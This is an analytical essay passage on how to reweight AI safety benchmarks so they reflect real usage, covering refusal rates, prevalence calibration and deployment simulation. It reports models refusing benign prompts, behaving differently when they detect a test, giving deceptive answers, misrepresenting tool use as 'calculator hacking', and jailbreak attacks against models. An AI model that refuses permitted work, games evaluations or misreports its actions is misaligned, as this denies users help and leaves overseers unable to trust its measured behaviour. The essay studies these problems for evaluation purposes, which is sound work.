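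| | Observed gap | Gap predicted with a single odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 30.9 pp | 56.1 pp |
| Borderline | 76.6 pp | 64.8 pp |
| Dual-use | 74.8 pp | 61.4 pp |
| Equal weights | 60.8 pp | 60.8 pp |
| 95/4/1 mix | 33.2 pp | 56.5 pp |

The score equations force the averages of the two columns to agree under the test's own weights, so the average looks right even though the estimate for every tier is wrong. Under the 95/4/1 mix, the regression without interactions overstates the gap by 23 percentage points. An analyst who plans to reweight should therefore include interactions between AI model and category, and compare predicted and observed rates in each category.

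Reweighting can also reverse which of two AI models refuses more. With equal weights, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 75.0% of prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 65.8%. But GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of benign prompts and Opus 4.6 only 33.3%, so under the 95/4/1 mix GPT-5.5 would refuse 58.0% and Opus 4.6 36.3%. If the remaining prompts are split four to one between borderline and dual-use, the order reverses when benign prompts exceed 58% of the total. This break-even point is often more useful than a single reweighted estimate, because a biologist may not know whether 90% or 99% of a laboratory's requests are benign but can be confident that the share is above 58%.

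### Weights from real conversations

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly on the share of responses that pass or fail. They recommend weighting failures by how often each kind of request occurs in practice:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark based on government and company policies, and prevalences from WildChat. The last two columns of the table convert their results to responses per million requests.

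| Category | Refusal rate | Share of WildChat | Published result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,000 |

The published results for violence and sexual content do not follow from the inputs. The table shows violence as the most frequent problem by a factor of almost ten, but the correct calculation puts sexual content first by a factor of about six. An appendix to the paper also puts sexual content first.

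The general argument still holds after the correction, because the share of prompts that Claude 3 Haiku did not refuse varies about ninefold across the four categories, while the calibrated frequencies vary about 800-fold. The numbers are out of date, since Claude 3 Haiku is a 2024 model and the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024.

Yu and colleagues state that this calibration preserves the ranking of AI models. It does so within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same prevalence, but it can change the ranking on a total across categories, as the reversal between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 shows. The formula also counts every answered request as a failure and assumes that an AI model refuses WildChat's requests as often as the benchmark's. But many of WildChat's sexual requests may be much milder than the benchmark prompts in the same category, and some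 may be acceptable to answer.

Another of their examples includes the number of users. It estimates the potential monthly harm from poor answers to US teenagers who write about suicide attempts. The total is about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The totals differ because the estimate is based on ChatGPT having 59% of the users and Claude 3%. Per conversation, the estimated harm was about one and a half times as high for Claude Sonnet 5. The total helps a public-health agency decide where to act first, but a parent choosing between the two products needs the figure per conversation.

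### What must hold for the results to carry over

Reweighting assumes that, within each category, the difference between the AI models is the same on real prompts as on test prompts. In symbols, for every category c,

average of (B − A) on target prompts in c = average of (B − A) on test prompts in c

The weights must also be accurate, the test must cover every category that occurs in practice, and the AI models must run under the same conditions in the test and in real use. Survey researchers make similar assumptions when they weight respondents by age or region to match a census, a method called post-stratification.

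A comparison needs only the difference between the models' rates to carry over to real use, but a difference in percentage points usually changes when the rates do. If the severe prompts in real use are easier to refuse than those in the test, A's and B's rates will both be lower, and the 10 pp gap between them will probably shrink.

Narrower categories make the assumption more plausible. For example, Anthropic's average refusal rate for the benign tier is more than four times the rate for structure prediction, so the average would mislead a laboratory that works only on protein structures. But narrower categories contain fewer prompts each, which widens the interval for any category with a large weight.

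No weight can repair a category that the test left out, but an analyst can calculate how much it might matter. If a share m of real prompts belongs to no tested category, then

difference = (1 − m) × difference on tested categories + m × difference on untested prompts

In the worst case for B, it would give harmful outputs on all the untested prompts and A would give none. If 99% of prompts of the tested kinds are mild, B's advantage of 1.1 pp would then disappear if m were just over 1%. If the models' rates of harmful output on untested prompts differ by at most 10 pp, m would have to reach almost 10%. Untested categories are a common problem. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed cover only risks that the designers had defined in advance.

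### Prompts chosen because they are difficult

Safety testers often collect prompts on which an existing AI model has failed. This selection happens within categories, so weighting the categories can't correct it, and it can make two AI models appear to differ when they don't.

Suppose an older AI model and its successor each produce harmful outputs on 100 of 1,000 severe prompts, and 50 of those prompts are the same for both. A developer builds a benchmark from the 100 prompts on which the older model failed. The older model fails on all 100 and the successor on 50, so the harmful-output rate seems to have halved. The two models have the same rate on the full 1,000 prompts, but the benchmark excludes the 50 on which only the successor fails.

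OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which attacker models generated jailbreak prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused these prompts less often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI notes that this is expected and that the results do not represent real traffic. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any of GPT-6 Astra's training data. This addresses the worry that the model had learned to recognise one attacker's style, but the prompts were still designed to defeat its predecessors. The card also includes attacks that adapt to each model's answers, which make the comparison fairer because they target each model's own weaknesses.

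The wording of prompts within a category can matter as much as their difficulty. *AIR-BENCH Live* replaced the prompts of AIR-BENCH 2024 with more realistic ones and used the same judge to score 14 AI models on both sets, from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 on the old English prompts to 0.62 on the new ones, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.61 to 0.64. The new version also added 21 risk categories to the original 314, but these are too few to explain the 0.22 change in the difference between the two models' scores.

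Writing style has a similar effect on tests of ability. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which AI models rewrote questions in the style of 1,200 imaginary people, who differed in age, education, native language and interests. The researchers discarded any version that had lost information needed for the answer, then used post-stratification to restore the original mix of easy and hard questions. For a single AI model, the change in performance still varied by 15% to 80% across groups of these imaginary people, and most styles lowered performance. Post-stratification could correct for difficulty because the researchers had measured it. An analyst cannot correct for style in a benchmark written entirely in formal English, because it contains no informal prompts to give more weight.

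### Different system prompts, filters and signs of a test

Even a representative set of prompts can give the wrong answer if the AI model runs under different instructions in the product than in the evaluation. Weidener and colleagues repeated 36 of their prompts under four other system prompts with five AI models. Across the system prompts, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. The Anthropic models refused more often under every system prompt, but the size of the gap would depend heavily on the instructions that a laboratory gave the other models.

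Filters create a similar problem. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's responses to difficult requests without the product's safeguards, whereas the Anthropic refusals in *RefusalBench* reflect the effects of any filters on the service. Of 2,223 such refusals, 2,218 had the same recorded reason, which suggests a standard filter or template. Reweighting prompts can't estimate results with filters from results without them, because a filter may block very different shares of requests in different categories.

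An AI model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as tests or real use, in a fresh session each time. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real users. Obvious clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". This shows that the model can distinguish tests from real use, but it doesn't show that the model behaves differently as a result.

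Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether such signals change behaviour. They gave AI models 20 tasks, each with a short introduction presenting it as part of a safety evaluation, a message from a live user or a standalone request. OLMo-3-Instruct refused 59.3% of the time when the introduction mentioned an evaluation, 55.0% when it mentioned a live user and 47.5% when it presented a standalone request. Three other models refused 9 to 20 pp less often when the introduction mentioned an evaluation than when it mentioned a live user. The difference in refusal rates between OLMo and one of these three could therefore shift by 13 to 24 pp between a test and real use, even with identical tasks. This is a small pilot study, and most of the contrast between model families disappeared when a different judge scored the responses.

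Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, instead rewrote 371 role-playing scenarios to look more like ordinary messages. Deceptive answers fell by 39.1 pp for Llama 3.3 70B, 29.1 pp for Claude 4.1 Opus and 2.7 pp for the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, though the last drop could be due to chance. Xiong and colleagues attribute the changes to the AI models' awareness of being tested, but some of the rewriting also changed the task. One original scenario asked the AI model to play an employee spreading rumours about a colleague. In the new version, a user who wanted to harm a colleague's reputation asked for advice. An AI model might reasonably play the part in the first case and refuse to help in the second, even if it was unaware of being tested in either.

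Both studies suggest that the shift differs between AI models, which makes it a problem for comparisons. If every model became 10 pp more cautious during tests, the differences between them would not change.

### Evaluations built from real traffic

The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to take the prompts from real use. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, studied a method they call deployment simulation:

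1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current AI model, and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new AI model write the next response.
4. Have a judge label the responses, and use the share with each kind of misbehaviour as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new AI model and compare the results.

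The sample already has the right mix of categories, difficulty and writing styles, so the analyst doesn't need to weight the categories. The study covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time in the categories where a comparison was possible. OpenAI's older benchmark of difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Those prompts also came from real conversations, so the poor result is probably due to how OpenAI selected them. The comparison is strong evidence against using a benchmark of past failures to forecast whether a product will become safer, although it covers only nine kinds of disallowed content.

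The simulation did less well at forecasting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall. The simulation's forecast was better in 11 of 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the AI model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

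Williams and colleagues traced the errors by having GPT-5.4 answer two sets of conversations, one from its own users and one from users of its predecessor. Switching between the sets changed each rate by a factor of at most about 2.5. The larger errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools responded. A representative sample of prompts is therefore not enough if the simulated environment is unrealistic.

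Developers have begun to publish figures of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results for both difficult and representative prompts. On difficult prompts about harassment, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's responses broke OpenAI's rules. On conversations that resembled recent traffic, the estimate was 0.056% of all responses. The second figure is about 300 times lower partly because it counts responses in every kind of conversation, and most conversations have nothing to do with harassment. The difference therefore does not mean that the model handles real requests for harassment 300 times as well as those in the benchmark.

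OpenAI expects the rate in the actual product to be even lower because the estimate leaves out other safeguards, but it warns that the method sometimes has significant biases. Removing personal information can also distort the results. GPT-5.5 appeared to invent facts more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details caused some false alarms. The card for GPT-6 Astra includes a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, whose requests may differ greatly from the public's.

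Outside researchers generally have no access to such data and must rely on public logs like WildChat, as the developers of Beam did for their refusal rates. WildChat's contributors got free access to older versions of ChatGPT in return for letting their conversations be published, so they may not resemble people who pay for a chatbot or use one at work. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, and those from 100,000 WildChat conversations by a factor of 2.44. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two AI models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

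An error factor of 2.44 is larger than the gap between A and B under the 99% mild mix, where A's rate is 1.9 times B's. Much of the error would cancel out in a comparison if it affected both AI models equally, but with a success rate of 63.9%, a good deal of it probably remains. WildChat therefore gives a rough idea of which problems are common, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two similar AI models.

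Private logs have gaps too. The OpenAI sample excludes business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who do not allow OpenAI to train on their data. It also goes out of date. The rate of the typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The interval around a reweighted difference does not account for these errors. A tester can get some idea of their size by calculating the difference separately for several periods or sources of traffic.

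### When an unrepresentative test is the right one

Ordinary traffic is not always the right target population. A person who wants instructions for a weapon will choose the prompts most likely to obtain them, even if such prompts are one in a million. The relevant comparison between A and B is then the 10 pp difference on severe prompts, or the difference on the most effective attacks testers can find. Averaging over a representative sample would hide this difference because almost all the conversations would be harmless.

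A determined attacker can also try repeatedly. If A gives a harmful output on 30% of severe prompts and B on 20%, and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts against A and an 89% chance against B. After 20 attempts, the chances are 99.9% and 98.8%. B's advantage has shrunk from 10 pp to about 1 pp, and neither AI model offers much protection. OpenAI accordingly reports GPT-6 Astra's resistance to adaptive attacks as a function of the number of attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them.

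Difficult prompts are also more informative when harm is rare. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, which means applying the category weights from the start of this section.

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is risky and that an AI model gives a dangerous answer to one risky prompt in 1,000. Dangerous answers to risky prompts then occur once per million prompts. A random sample of 1 million prompts would contain one such answer on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. A test of 100,000 risky prompts would find about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The tester then multiplies that rate by the weight of risky prompts in ordinary traffic, 1 in 1,000, to estimate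 how often these answers occur there.

This estimate covers only the prompts the tester recognised as risky. If the tester also tries 100,000 ordinary prompts and finds no dangerous answers, the 95% upper limit for those prompts is about 3 in 100,000, or 30 per million. That is 30 times the rate measured on the risky prompts, so the total could be far higher than the estimate from the risky prompts alone.
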